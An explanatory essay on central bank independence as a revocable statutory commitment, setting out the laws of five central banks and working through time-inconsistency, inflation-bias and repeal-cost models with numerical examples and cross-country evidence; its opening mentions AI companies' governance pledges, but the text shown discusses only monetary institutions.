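# Central bank independence as a revocable commitment, and the comparison with AI companies' governance pledges

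## What central bank independence is and who can repeal it

Central bank independence is a central bank's freedom to set monetary policy, mainly interest rates, without instructions from the government. In most countries that have it, it rests on an ordinary statute that the legislature can repeal. Yet for decades, governments in many of these countries have accepted interest rates they disliked, and economists, legal scholars and political scientists have long asked why. A similar question arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Several have made pledges about who controls them and how they will handle dangerous models, and in most cases the company can withdraw its own pledge.

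### Interest rates, prices and elections

A central bank is the bank where commercial banks and the government hold their accounts. Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, describes its purpose as stable money and sound banking, and notes that no other institution conducts monetary policy to keep prices stable. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) conducts monetary policy in the United States, the Bank of England in the United Kingdom, and the European Central Bank (ECB) in the countries that use the euro.

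The main instrument is a short-term interest rate. Commercial banks keep deposits at the central bank, which chooses the interest those deposits earn. A commercial bank that can get 5 per cent there at no risk has little reason to lend to a household or a firm for less, so when the central bank raises its rate, new mortgages and business loans soon cost more. Families put off buying houses and firms put off building. Shops and factories sell less, take on fewer workers and find it harder to raise their prices. When the central bank cuts its rate, people borrow and spend more, employers hire, and wages and prices climb faster as workers and goods run short. Rate changes also work through the exchange rate, which Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, discussed alongside the interest rate in his speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. A cut tends to weaken the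 currency, which helps exporters and makes imports more expensive.

An interest rate cut usually raises employment well before it raises inflation, often by a year or more. A government that controlled rates could therefore cut them some months before an election, so that employment rose in time for the vote and prices rose afterwards. Economists call this pattern the political business cycle, and Debelle names the temptation to overheat the economy before an election as one of the main reasons for independence. He thought the cycle was no longer discussed much in rich countries, but he would not assume it had gone for good, and he considered it still an issue in several emerging markets.

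Governments want low interest rates to reduce their own borrowing costs as well as to win elections. Some central banks, including the Bank of England, were founded to finance the state. Lastra calls the danger in this relationship the "fatal embrace" and illustrates it with a 1797 cartoon in which the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street, the Bank's nickname, fends off the prime minister's advances. She sees the same danger in central banks' large purchases of government bonds after 2008 and during the pandemic.

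### Independence in law and in practice

Legal independence is independence written into a statute or treaty. In Britain, the Treasury, the finance ministry, had held a general power to give the Bank of England directions since 1946. Section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* added the words "except in relation to monetary policy" to that power.

Independence in practice is how far the government actually leaves the bank alone, which can be more or less than the law provides. In Britain, practical independence came before the statute. *The Bank of England Act* (Rodgers 1998) records that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee began as an interim body under a letter that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, sent to the Governor on 6 May 1997. The Act came into force on 1 June 1998, so the committee worked for almost thirteen months while the Treasury's 1946 power remained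 unchanged. In the United States, Fed governors already had long fixed terms during the Second World War, but Lastra, drawing on economic historians, describes the wartime Fed as a vehicle for financing the war. The Fed began to act as an autonomous authority after an agreement with the Treasury in March 1951, for which Congress passed no new law.

Economists also separate goal independence, the freedom to choose the target, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach a target that someone else has set. Debelle and the economist Stanley Fischer made this distinction in 1994 and argued that politicians should choose the goal, leave the bank to pursue it, and hold the bank accountable for the result. Britain works this way. The Chancellor defines price stability at least once a year in a letter to the Governor, which the Treasury publishes in its *HMT monetary policy remit*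 series, and the committee then picks the interest rate. The Fed also has some goal independence, because in 1977 Congress gave it the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates without attaching numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2025), the Fed itself has defined stable prices as inflation of 2 per cent a year since 2012.

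### What five laws provide

The differences between central banks are easiest to see in the rules on appointment, dismissal, targets and amendment.

| Central bank and law | Who appoints and who can remove policymakers | Length of terms | Who sets the target | What would change the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Federal Reserve Act | The President appoints the seven governors with the Senate's consent and may remove them "for cause" | 14 years; 4 years as chair | Congress names the goals; the Fed chose the 2 per cent figure | A majority in both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
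| United Kingdom: *Bank of England Act 1998* | The Crown appoints the Governor and Deputy Governors on ministers' advice; the Chancellor appoints four outside members. The Bank may remove them, with the Chancellor's consent, for long absence, bankruptcy, inability or unfitness | Governor 8 years, once only; Deputy Governors 5; outside members 3 | The Treasury, at least once a year | An ordinary Act of Parliament |
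| New Zealand: Reserve Bank Acts of 1989 and 2021 | The government appoints the Governor on the recommendation of the Bank's board and may remove the Governor for cause; under the 1989 Act that included missing the target | Governor 5 years; outside members reappointed in 2022 got 3 | The government, in a published remit; before 2019, the finance minister and the Governor by written agreement | An ordinary Act of a single-chamber parliament |
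| Germany before the euro: Bundesbank Act 1957 | The Federal President appointed the directors on the federal government's nomination, and the heads of the state central banks on that of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. No clause let ministers dismiss them over policy | 8 years as a rule | The Bundesbank; the Act gave it the task of safeguarding the currency, with no number | An ordinary federal statute |
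| ECB: EU treaties and the ECB's Statute | The European Council, made up of national leaders, appoints the six Executive Board members; each country names its own central bank governor. The EU's Court of Justice may retire a Board member for incapacity or serious misconduct, at the ECB's own request | Board 8 years, not renewable; national governors at least 5 | The ECB; the treaty makes price stability its primary objective, with no number | Agreement of every member state, and ratification in each |

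The American rules limit a President's influence largely through timing. Under section 10 of the Act, which the Federal Reserve publishes with its amendments, no more than one governor's term may run out in any two years, and a governor who has served a full term cannot have another. A President who serves four years can thus count on filling two of the seven seats, plus any that fall vacant early. The seven governors also share the interest-rate vote with the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four presidents of the other regional Reserve Banks, who vote in rotation (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The White House does not pick these regional presidents. Certain directors of each regional bank choose its president for five years, subject to the approval of the Fed's Board, according to *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents have "for cause" employment protection?* (Wilcox, 2026).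 The word "cause" is less clear. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation observes that Congress never defined it, although the legislative history suggests that Congress meant to shield the Board from presidential meddling. Its meaning came before the Supreme Court in 2026.

British ministers have much more say over who sits on the committee. According to the Bank of England, it has nine members: the Governor, three Deputy Governors, the Bank's chief economist and the four outsiders. The Crown appoints the Governor and the deputies on the advice of the prime minister and the Chancellor, so the government of the day chooses eight of the nine, including the outsiders. It cannot easily remove them afterwards. The Bank can dismiss a member only if it is satisfied that one of the listed grounds exists and the Chancellor consents, and it would take a strained reading of "unfit" to cover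 someone who voted to raise rates. A section that Parliament added to the *Bank of England Act 1998* in 2016 gives the government a less conspicuous way to change the committee. After consulting the Governor, the Treasury may by order create a further Deputy Governor with a seat on the committee, in place of a member whom the Governor would have appointed. The Treasury can also abolish a deputy's post, but whoever holds the post at the time keeps it.

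New Zealand's 1989 Act gave the Governor alone the final word on interest rates and, as Debelle recalls, made the Governor directly accountable for any failure to achieve price stability. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* rewrote the Act's purpose clause to add employment to the bank's objective, and moved interest rate decisions to a committee. Banking Day's *New charter and remit for RBNZ* reported that bank staff would hold most of the seats and that a Treasury representative would sit with them. Three years later Parliament passed a new Act, which, according to the law firm Buddle Findlay, repealed several parts of the old one and carried over the 2018 changes. In December 2023, after a change of government, Parliament removed employment from the objective.

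Germany's Bundesbank had to support the government's general economic policy as far as its own task allowed, but under section 12 of the 1957 Act it took no instructions from the government. The federal government nominated only some members of the council that set interest rates, because the heads of the state central banks also sat on it. The constitution required a federal central bank but left its independence to ordinary law. The EU treaty contains a similar ban on instructions in what is now Article 130, which also commits national governments not to try to influence the ECB's decision-makers.

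### An ordinary majority could end it

National legislatures can change all of these five arrangements except the ECB's by their normal procedures. In the American case, the law explicitly reserves that power. The Federal Reserve's *Section 31. Reservation of right to amend* reads in full, "The right to amend, alter, or repeal this Act is hereby expressly reserved." Congress has never changed this section.

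Legislatures have repeatedly used their right to change central bank laws. Congress lengthened Federal Reserve governors' terms from ten years to twelve in 1933 and to fourteen in 1935, according to the notes published with the statute on GovInfo, the federal publishing service. The 1935 Act also ended the automatic Board seats of the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official. In Britain, the *Bank of England Act 1998* originally gave the Governor a five-year term, and a 2012 Act made it eight. These changes mostly gave the banks more independence, and none returned control of interest rates to ministers. But the same legislatures could shorten those terms, and Congress could put the Treasury Secretary back on the Board.

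Repealing central bank independence is harder in some countries than in others. An American bill needs the President's approval or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Senate rules usually require sixty of a hundred votes to close debate. A British prime minister with a firm majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer obstacles, and the Treasury already has a reserve power to direct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", which no Chancellor has used.

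Governments still adopted such laws, and did so quickly in the 1990s. New Zealand legislated in 1989. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, made independence a condition of joining the monetary union, so the eleven countries that adopted the euro in January 1999 first had to bring their central bank laws into line. By 1994, in Debelle's words, central bank independence was "all the rage", and Britain followed in 1997 and 1998. Outside Europe, lenders often pushed for the change. Lastra notes that the International Monetary Fund frequently made independence a condition of its loans, and that the reform became a "graduation issue" for countries that wanted to display sound finances. A government that legislates to satisfy a lender may care little about the law once it has the loan, which is one reason the spread of these laws may not show that central banks became independent in practice.

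### "Cannot be undone" and "will not be undone"

Lastra compares central bank independence to Ulysses tied to the mast. After the inflation of the 1970s, she writes, governments needed something to restrain them from acting badly under pressure. The comparison slightly overstates how binding the statutes are. Ulysses had his crew tie him up and plug their ears with wax, so nobody obeyed when he begged for release, but a legislature that makes its central bank independent can vote to reverse that decision. Euro countries are closer to Ulysses's position because none can change the arrangement without the others' agreement, but each can still leave the EU, as Britain, which never adopted the euro, did in 2020.

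So hardly any central bank has independence that a government strictly cannot undo. The claim that matters is the weaker one, that the government will not undo it. A commitment is an arrangement that deters or prevents someone from abandoning a declared course, and credibility is the degree to which other people expect the course to be kept. The deterrent need not be legal, and people's expectations may rest on things outside the statute. Between mid-2010 and mid-2012, when Parliament could have repealed the Act at any time, British inflation ran above target for a long stretch, yet Debelle points out that expectations of future inflation held steady and wages remained subdued. He takes this as a sign that the Bank's credibility was well entrenched, though he admits that he cannot separate the effect of independence from that of the inflation target.

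A government can also weaken a central bank's independence without changing the law, by filling vacancies with people who share its wishes or by pressing the Governor in private. Wilkins (2026) argues in *Central Bank Independence* that independence requires governance as well as legal protection. Anyone who lends to a government for ten years, or signs a long wage contract, is therefore relying on the legislature to leave the law in place and on the people in charge to keep behaving as the law intends.

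## Why a promise of low inflation is hard to believe, and what delegation changes

A wage contract fixes pay for a year or more before anyone knows how prices will change. If a union believes the government's promise of stable prices, it settles for a small rise. Once pay is fixed, the government has a reason to let prices climb, because higher prices make labour cheaper and firms hire more workers. Unions and employers can see this coming when they bargain, which makes the promise hard to believe. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) still treats it as the basic economic rationale for independent central banks.

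### Dams, patents and wages

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, introduced the problem with two cases outside monetary policy. In the first, a government wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams there. People know that once the houses stand, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers follow with dams and levees. The second case is patents. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have little reason to invent. Governments fix the length of patent protection in advance, and hardly anyone proposes settling it case by case afterwards.

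Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who shares society's goals and knows exactly what each measure will do. This policymaker still does badly, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later, and nothing makes a later government consider how those expectations affected earlier decisions. The background paper to their shared Nobel Prize (2004) identifies this as their article's key insight and applies it to tax rates as well as monetary policy.

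*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) developed Kydland and Prescott's inflation example into a theory of why inflation is too high on average. In the paper's model, the public works out what the policymaker will want to do and sets its expectations accordingly.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and do not describe any actual economy. Call inflation π, the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts πᵉ, and output above its normal level y, all in per cent. Output departs from normal only when inflation surprises people:

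y = π − πᵉ

The government dislikes inflation and would like output to be 4 per cent above normal. It tries to make the following loss as small as possible, and the same loss measures how badly off society is:

Loss = ½[π² + 0.5(y − 4)²]

The 0.5 is the weight on output relative to inflation. According to Barro and Gordon, a well-meaning government wants more than normal output because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, which makes normal employment lower than society would like. The problem would not exist without that gap.

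Suppose first that the government promises zero inflation, the public believes it, and the government keeps its word. Then π, πᵉ and y are all zero, and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4.

If the public believes the promise and the government reconsiders after contracts are signed, expected inflation is fixed at zero. Output y then equals π, and the government minimises ½[π² + 0.5(π − 4)²]. A small increase in inflation adds π per unit to the loss and removes 0.5(4 − π) per unit by raising output. The two effects balance when 1.5π = 2, at inflation of 1.33. Output is then 1.33 above normal, and the loss is ½[1.78 + 0.5 × 7.11] = 2.67. The temptation, which is the government's immediate gain from breaking its promise, is 4 − 2.67 = 1.33.

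The public understands this and will not keep expecting zero inflation. For any expected rate πᵉ, the same calculation gives the government's best choice as π = (πᵉ + 4)/3. If people expect 1.33, it chooses 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it chooses 1.93. The government's choice matches the expected rate only at 2. Because people expect that rate, output is only at its normal level, and the loss is ½[4 + 0.5 × 16] = 6.

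| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output against normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The public believes the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | +1.33 | 2.67 |
| Nobody believes the promise and the government does what then suits it best | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Nobody believes the promise and the government delivers zero inflation anyway | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

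The extra 2 points of inflation are the inflation bias. Society gets the inflation but none of the additional output that tempted the government. The last row shows why an honest government cannot ignore the sceptics. If wages already allow for inflation of 2, delivering zero causes a recession.

In the example the bias is the weight on output times the government's ambition, 0.5 × 4. Barro and Gordon used the general version of this formula to predict that inflation should rise when normal unemployment rises, and when larger government widens the gap between normal and desirable employment. They also pointed out that a government can want surprise inflation because it shrinks the real value of public debt, so heavy debts and wars should raise the inflation that people expect. They thought urging such a government to keep prices stable was as pointless as urging firms to produce more from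 the same inputs. In their view economists had no useful advice on day-to-day policy and could help only by proposing better institutions. Barro and Gordon showed in a companion paper that fear of losing the public's trust can partly substitute for such institutions, but in their model it does not generally achieve the ideal outcome.

### Handing the decision to somebody else

One remedy is to delegate the decision to a separate body with its own goals or terms of office. Barro and Gordon observed in a footnote that society might do better with a policymaker whose preferences differ from its own. Rogoff (1985) developed the idea in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. His central banker, whom economists call "conservative", dislikes inflation more than society does.

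If society appoints a central banker who gives output a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the inflation bias becomes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The public expects inflation of 0.4 and gets it, so output is normal. Society's loss, measured with its own weight of 0.5, is ½[0.16 + 8] = 4.08, only slightly more than the loss of 4 under a promise of zero inflation that everybody believes.

On these figures a banker who cared nothing for output would do better still, with a loss of exactly 4. Rogoff stops short of that because economies suffer shocks. Suppose an oil crisis takes 3 per cent off output after workers have signed their contracts. Policymakers with society's weights would allow an extra point of inflation and limit the fall in output to 2 per cent. The conservative banker, with a weight of 0.1 on output, would allow only an extra 0.27 points, so output would fall by 2.73 per cent. A banker indifferent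 to output would let it fall by the full 3. In this example the conservative banker does better on average than the indifferent one once the standard deviation of such shocks exceeds about 1.4 per cent of output. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

Many economists saw Germany's Bundesbank as a real example of Rogoff's banker, and its record shows the drawback he had in mind. Debelle and Fischer noted that it kept prices stable in the early 1980s and again in 1993–94, but with large losses of output. They found this puzzling, since a bank with that much credibility should not have needed two big recessions to hold inflation down.

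Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the banker's pay and leaving the banker's preferences alone. In the example, the government would charge the banker a penalty worth 2 units of loss for each point of inflation. This cancels the incentive to raise output, so the banker delivers zero inflation on average and society's loss is 4. The banker still responds to shocks as society would wish, allowing one point of inflation after the oil crisis and holding the fall in output to 2.

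Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an inflation target can have the same effect as a contract. The government can remove the bias by setting the bank a target equal to the best inflation rate minus the bias. With the numbers used here, the target would be −2, and the bank would overshoot it by 2 points, producing zero inflation. New Zealand's 1989 Act let the government dismiss the Governor for missing the inflation target. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged this the closest arrangement to a contract in practice, but added that it had not really been tested yet.

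### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

The government has to enforce the contract. Bennett McCallum, an American monetary economist, argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that if nothing can bind a government absolutely, the difficulty applies to the government and its central bank together as much as to the bank alone. Contracts between them therefore "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. He repeated the argument in *Crucial issues concerning central bank independence* (1996).

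The example shows what he meant. Once Walsh's contract is in force and workers have signed their own contracts expecting zero inflation, the government would prefer inflation of 1.33, because its loss would drop from 4 to 2.67. It can get this by waiving the banker's penalty or appointing a different banker. The public can foresee this, just as it saw through the original promise, so it expects inflation of 2 and the loss returns to 6. Bibow (2001), in *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence*, reports a similar doubt from the economist Alan Blinder, who rejected the contract approach because the government may lack the incentive to enforce it.

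The same goes for Rogoff's banker and for any central bank whose independence rests on a statute that the legislature can repeal. If McCallum is right, a central bank law makes the promise of the government that passed it no more credible.

### What it costs to override the bank

His argument assumes that the government can override the bank at no cost. The repeal cost, c, is the cost to the maker of an arrangement of overriding or abolishing it. It is measured in the same units as the loss and includes everything that makes the step unpleasant, from the votes needed in parliament to a falling currency. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the bank always delivers zero inflation. The public forms its expectations, workers sign contracts, and the government then decides whether to incur c and set inflation itself.

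If the public trusts the bank, expected inflation is zero. The government's loss is then 4 if it leaves the bank alone and 2.67 plus c if it overrides the bank, where c is the cost of overriding. It therefore overrides only if c is below 1.33.

If the public expects an override, wages already allow for inflation of 2 per cent. If the bank is left alone and still delivers zero inflation, output falls 2 per cent below normal and the loss is 9. If the government overrides the bank, the loss is 6 plus c, the cost of the override. Before counting that cost, the government gains 3, more than twice what it gains when the public expects no override, because overriding the bank now also prevents a recession.

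So if c is below 1.33, the government overrides the bank whatever the public believes, and McCallum's objection holds in full. If c is above 3, the government never gains from an override, and people who understand its position have no reason to expect one. In between, the outcome depends on what people believe. Suppose c is 2. If the public trusts the bank, an override would gain the government only 1.33, which is less than c, so it leaves the bank alone. If the public distrusts the bank, an override gains the government 3, so it steps in. Either belief proves correct, but the government would much prefer trust, because its loss is then 4 rather than 8, including the cost of the override. At this value of c, the government steps in once expected inflation rises above about 0.9.

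A revocable law can therefore make low inflation believable if repealing it would cost the government more than it stands to gain. But when that cost is in the middle range, the outcome also depends on what people expect. The same statute, with the same repeal cost and equally tempted governments, could hold in one country and fail in another if expectations differed. It could also hold for decades and then fail with its text unchanged, if something persuaded lenders and unions that the government would override it. Observers who saw only the decades when it held could not easily tell whether the cost was above 3 or a little above 1.33.

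The size of the temptation matters as much as the repeal cost. Suppose the government comes to want output 6 per cent above normal, perhaps because an election is near. It now gains 3 by overriding a trusted bank and 6.75 by overriding a distrusted one. A repeal cost of 2.5 was enough to protect a trusted bank when the government wanted output 4 per cent above normal, but it is now too low to protect even a fully trusted one. Because losses depend on squared deviations from the government's targets, a government that wants twice as much extra output gains four times as much from an override.

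The argument so far assumes that a government suffers for breaking an arrangement, and a sceptic could ask why it would not suffer equally for breaking a promise of low inflation, without a central bank. Delegation probably helps because it makes a breach easier to see. Barro and Gordon remarked that when people have only partial information, policymakers will be tempted to claim that past government actions did not cause the inflation. Voters may find it hard to prove otherwise. Dismissing a governor or repealing an Act, by contrast, happens on a particular day, and everyone knows who did it. The government cannot deny such a breach, so others can punish it more easily. This advantage is weaker when the government influences the bank through private pressure or friendly appointments.

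### Where the cost might come from

Several economists have answered McCallum by asking what deters a government from overriding the central bank. In *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, Driffill and Rotondi (2003) model a government that incurs a penalty whenever it replaces the central banker, which is intended to protect the bank's independence. They show that, with suitable incentive schemes for the bank, delegation can then sustain zero inflation in economies with relatively high discount rates, which could not manage it otherwise. People in these economies care less about the future, so a government is less afraid of losing its reputation. If Driffill and Rotondi are right, delegation is most useful to the governments least able to make a credible promise on their own. Rules such as the Federal Reserve's fourteen-year terms and removal only "for cause" would matter in their model because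 they deter a government from changing the people in charge.

Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (2001) explicitly addresses McCallum's second fallacy. Giordani and Spagnolo argue that political institutions make the delegation hard to renegotiate once a country has agreed to it. Their example, the ECB, suits the argument best because changing its treaty requires the agreement of every member state. New Zealand is a much harder case for them, since its single-chamber parliament rewrote its central bank law in 2018, 2021 and 2023. How much such obstacles matter in different countries is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

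Henrik Jensen's 1997 article also let the government revise the banker's terms at a cost, but was less optimistic about how much delegation achieves. A cost may reduce the bias without eliminating it, partly because of how the cost varies with the size of the override. In the calculation above, the government bears the full cost c for any override, however small. Suppose instead that the cost grows with the amount of inflation the government forces on the bank, say as 2π². A small override then costs almost nothing, so the government always overrides the bank at least a little. Inflation works out at 0.4, the same as with the conservative banker whose weight on output was 0.1. Raising the cost lowers inflation further but never to zero.

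Both kinds of cost seem to exist in practice. Repeal is all or nothing, and a government that attempts it bears most of the cost at once. Filling a vacancy with somebody slightly more willing to cut rates has very little cost. Governments that want easier money are therefore likely to try appointments and pressure long before they touch the statute, and even a bank with a strong law is likely to show some inflation bias.

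The political economist Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that the cost of repeal can be too high, whereas the replies so far treat a high cost as a good thing. As Bibow describes her proposal, the government keeps the power to overrule a conservative central banker, at a cost, because the banker's stubbornness does the most damage in extreme conditions. Suppose the repeal cost, c, is 5, comfortably above the range in which distrust is self-fulfilling. In ordinary years the government leaves the bank alone. Then a rare disaster cuts output by 6 per cent. If the bank still delivers zero inflation, the loss is 25. Overruling it would reduce the loss to 16.67, or 21.67 with the cost of 5 included, so the government would overrule the bank and be right to do so.

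In Lohmann's account, the government need not actually override the bank. The banker knows when an override is coming and gives way just enough to prevent it, which in this example means allowing inflation of about 0.75. An outside observer would see that the bank had never been overruled and might credit the law, though part of the reason would be that the bank gave way in time. The British Treasury's unused power to direct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances" looks much like Lohmann's clause. Lohmann's arrangement works only if disasters are rare. If the government overruled the bank every other year, unions would build the resulting inflation into wages.

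Flexibility also makes a bank easier to defend in normal times. When the public trusts the bank, the government gains 1.33 by overriding one that always delivers zero inflation, but only 0.85 by overriding a conservative banker who delivers 0.4. When the public expects an override, the gains are 3 and 1.59. A repeal cost of 1.6 would therefore fully protect the conservative banker, but would protect the rigid bank only while the public trusted it. Society's loss is slightly larger with the conservative banker, 4.08 against 4.

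### Do governments really behave this way?

The argument so far assumes that policymakers would surprise the public with inflation if they could, and several economists think this is a caricature. The other fallacy McCallum identified in his 1995 paper is that a central bank must give in to temptation unless something binds it. He thought a bank could simply choose not to chase extra output. Barro and Gordon themselves note in a footnote that if the policymaker regards normal unemployment as the right level, the inflation bias disappears even with full discretion. In the example, this means replacing the 4 in the policymaker's loss with zero. The best choice is then zero inflation, and everybody expects it.

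Bibow finds the model's policymaker implausible, because the policymaker is clever enough to solve the whole problem yet keeps trying for extra output that everyone knows is out of reach, which Bibow calls "chasing the moon". He also notes that German wage contracts typically last a year, and he estimates that surprise inflation takes about twice as long to work its way through the economy. If he is right, unions could renegotiate before the surprise arrived, and the central bank could not cheat them in the way the model requires.

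The timing objection is strong for wages but weaker against the version in which a government inflates away its debt. An investor who buys a ten-year bond at a fixed rate cannot renegotiate when prices start to rise two years later, so the lag that protects the union does not protect the investor. For governments with large fixed-rate debts, the temptation to inflate may be realistic even if the model's story about jobs is not.

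The model also has trouble explaining why American inflation climbed in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. As Bibow points out, a constant temptation produces a constant bias, so it cannot account for these changes on its own. Barro and Gordon explained the rise by arguing that normal unemployment had increased over the preceding ten to fifteen years, which strengthens the temptation. A later paper by Peter Ireland, which Bibow discusses, extended the argument to the fall in inflation, attributing it to favourable shocks that lowered normal unemployment. Bibow thinks the dates rule this out. The Fed under Paul Volcker tightened policy sharply at the end of the 1970s, just as adverse shocks were pushing unemployment and inflation higher, and a severe recession followed. That looks much more like a deliberate decision to bring inflation down than the result of a smaller temptation.

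Elected politicians sometimes chose to reduce inflation themselves. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, recalls that Margaret Thatcher's government brought British inflation under control before the Bank of England was independent, and that François Mitterrand reversed his own inflationary experiment in France. President Carter chose Volcker. These cases show that a government can resist the temptation to inflate without delegating, though they do not show how often governments do.

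Forder mainly objects to the step from the theory to the policy. Kydland and Prescott, and later Barro and Gordon, described a problem facing "the policymaker". Barro and Gordon wrote that they meant to model a monetary authority such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors already had long terms and protection against dismissal. Economists then took the theory as a reason to make central banks independent, as if changing who the policymaker is would remove the problem. Forder is right that independence alone changes nothing in the model. The central banker must also have different goals from the government, as Rogoff proposed, or face different penalties, as Walsh proposed, and the government must stand to lose something by interfering.

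McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, argues for independence without assuming that policymakers try to fool the public. In his account, a rate cut creates jobs before it raises prices, so an impatient policymaker accepts higher inflation. He therefore wants a central bank that can take the whole future into account, and he opposed proposals in Congress that year to have politicians appoint the regional Federal Reserve presidents, whom he considered better insulated from Washington. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* gives another reason for independence. It notes that Rogoff, Lohmann and Walsh all assume that the central problem is inflation bias, and it argues for giving specialists control of policy so that advances in economic understanding reach decisions quickly.

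Both arguments hold even if no government has ever tried to surprise a union with inflation, but McCallum's 1995 objection still applies to them. An impatient government that hands interest rates to a patient bank is still impatient the following year, and a government that defers to experts can stop deferring when it dislikes their advice. On any of these accounts, the bank keeps its independence only while the government would lose more than it would gain by interfering.

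## What the law achieves: legislative obstacles and the record across countries

The number of votes required to repeal a central bank law is the only deterrent to repeal that anyone can look up in a constitution. If this requirement is what protects central banks, similar laws should hold inflation down more in countries where it is harder to meet.

### Who has to agree to a repeal

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who built a theory on the idea in the 1990s, argued that counting chambers and presidents is not enough, because two chambers controlled by one disciplined party amount to a single veto player. A second chamber makes repeal harder only when the people who control it want something different from those who control the first.

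The government in the earlier example wants extra output and gains 1.33 by overriding a trusted bank. If the governing party, A, has a majority in a single-chamber parliament, legislative procedure is almost no obstacle to an override. Something else must then be deterring the government if it leaves the bank alone.

Suppose a rival party, B, controls a second chamber. B is content with normal output but otherwise has the same preferences as A. While the bank is in charge, B's loss is zero. If A takes over and sets inflation at 1.33, B's loss rises to 1.33, so B votes no. A could offer a concession on another bill, but it would have to be worth at least 1.33 to B, which is A's entire gain from taking over. B is also competing in an upcoming election and has little wish to help A create a boom before it.

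Even with a second chamber, the parties can still make a deal. If they agreed to let inflation rise only to 0.67, A would gain 1 and B would lose 0.33, so A could secure B's consent with a modest concession on another issue. B also has less reason to resist once the public distrusts the bank. Wages then allow for inflation of 2 per cent, and leaving the bank alone means a recession, which B also dislikes. B would lose only 1 from an override and A would gain 3, so A could compensate B and keep most of the gain. Procedural protection is therefore weakest when the public already expects the bank to let inflation rise.

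Veto players protect only the text of the law. In the United States, a bare majority of the Senate is enough to confirm a new member of the Fed's Board, but not to rewrite the Federal Reserve Act. The political scientist Deborah Mabbett points out that having several veto players shields a central bank from interference but can also block the cooperation with the finance ministry needed in a financial crisis.

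### Do veto players make the law work?

Moser (1999), in *Checks and balances, and the supply of central bank independence*, grouped the rich countries of the OECD by how far law-making requires the consent of bodies with different preferences. Countries with strong checks had given their central banks more legal independence, and legal independence was associated with low inflation mainly in those countries. This fits his reasoning that a law granting independence persuades few people if parliament can repeal it alone.

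If the countries with the strongest checks also have the most independent banks, as his result suggests, the checks may be holding inflation down without any help from the banks. In an article on the Bundesbank, Lohmann (1998) similarly proposed that institutional checks and balances could by themselves stop politicians from expanding the money supply before elections.

Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The Limits of Delegation*, used data from rich and poor countries to estimate whether the number of veto players changed the relation between a central bank's legal independence and inflation. This separates the direct effect of veto players on inflation from their effect on how well the central bank law works. The same degree of legal independence was associated with lower inflation where there were several veto players, and more so where those players were further apart politically. Governments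 in countries with several veto players were also less likely to replace the governor for political reasons. Where one party could change the law alone, Keefer and Stasavage found no dependable benefit from legal independence.

In *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, Keefer and Stasavage (2002) argued that veto players should matter for central bank independence but make no difference to exchange rate pegs, which are promises to hold a currency at a fixed price against another. They reported cross-country evidence in support. This is hard to explain if countries with many veto players are simply better run, since good government ought to help both. The comparison does not settle the matter, however, because governments choose whether to peg.

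### Turning a statute into a number

All this work needs a score for each central bank law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the most influential index in 1992, covering 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They coded sixteen features of each statute, using weights listed in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008). Eight features on limits to the bank's lending to the government carry half the score, four on the governor's appointment and dismissal carry 20 per cent, three on who makes policy carry 15 per cent, and one on the bank's objective carries the remaining 15 per cent. No feature covers how hard the law is to amend, so two banks with identical statutes get identical scores even if parliament can repeal one law in a week and repealing the other requires a treaty.

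Later datasets cover more countries and years. Ana Carolina Garriga's 2016 dataset applies Cukierman's scheme to 182 countries. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) cites her count of 266 reforms of central bank statutes between 1985 and 2012, excluding new regional central banks. Of these, 77 per cent strengthened independence and some of the others weakened it, so legislatures do use their power to take independence back. Davide Romelli's index, used in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, 2025), covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It groups 42 criteria under six equally weighted headings, so limits on lending to the government count for a sixth of the score instead of the half they count for in Cukierman's scheme.

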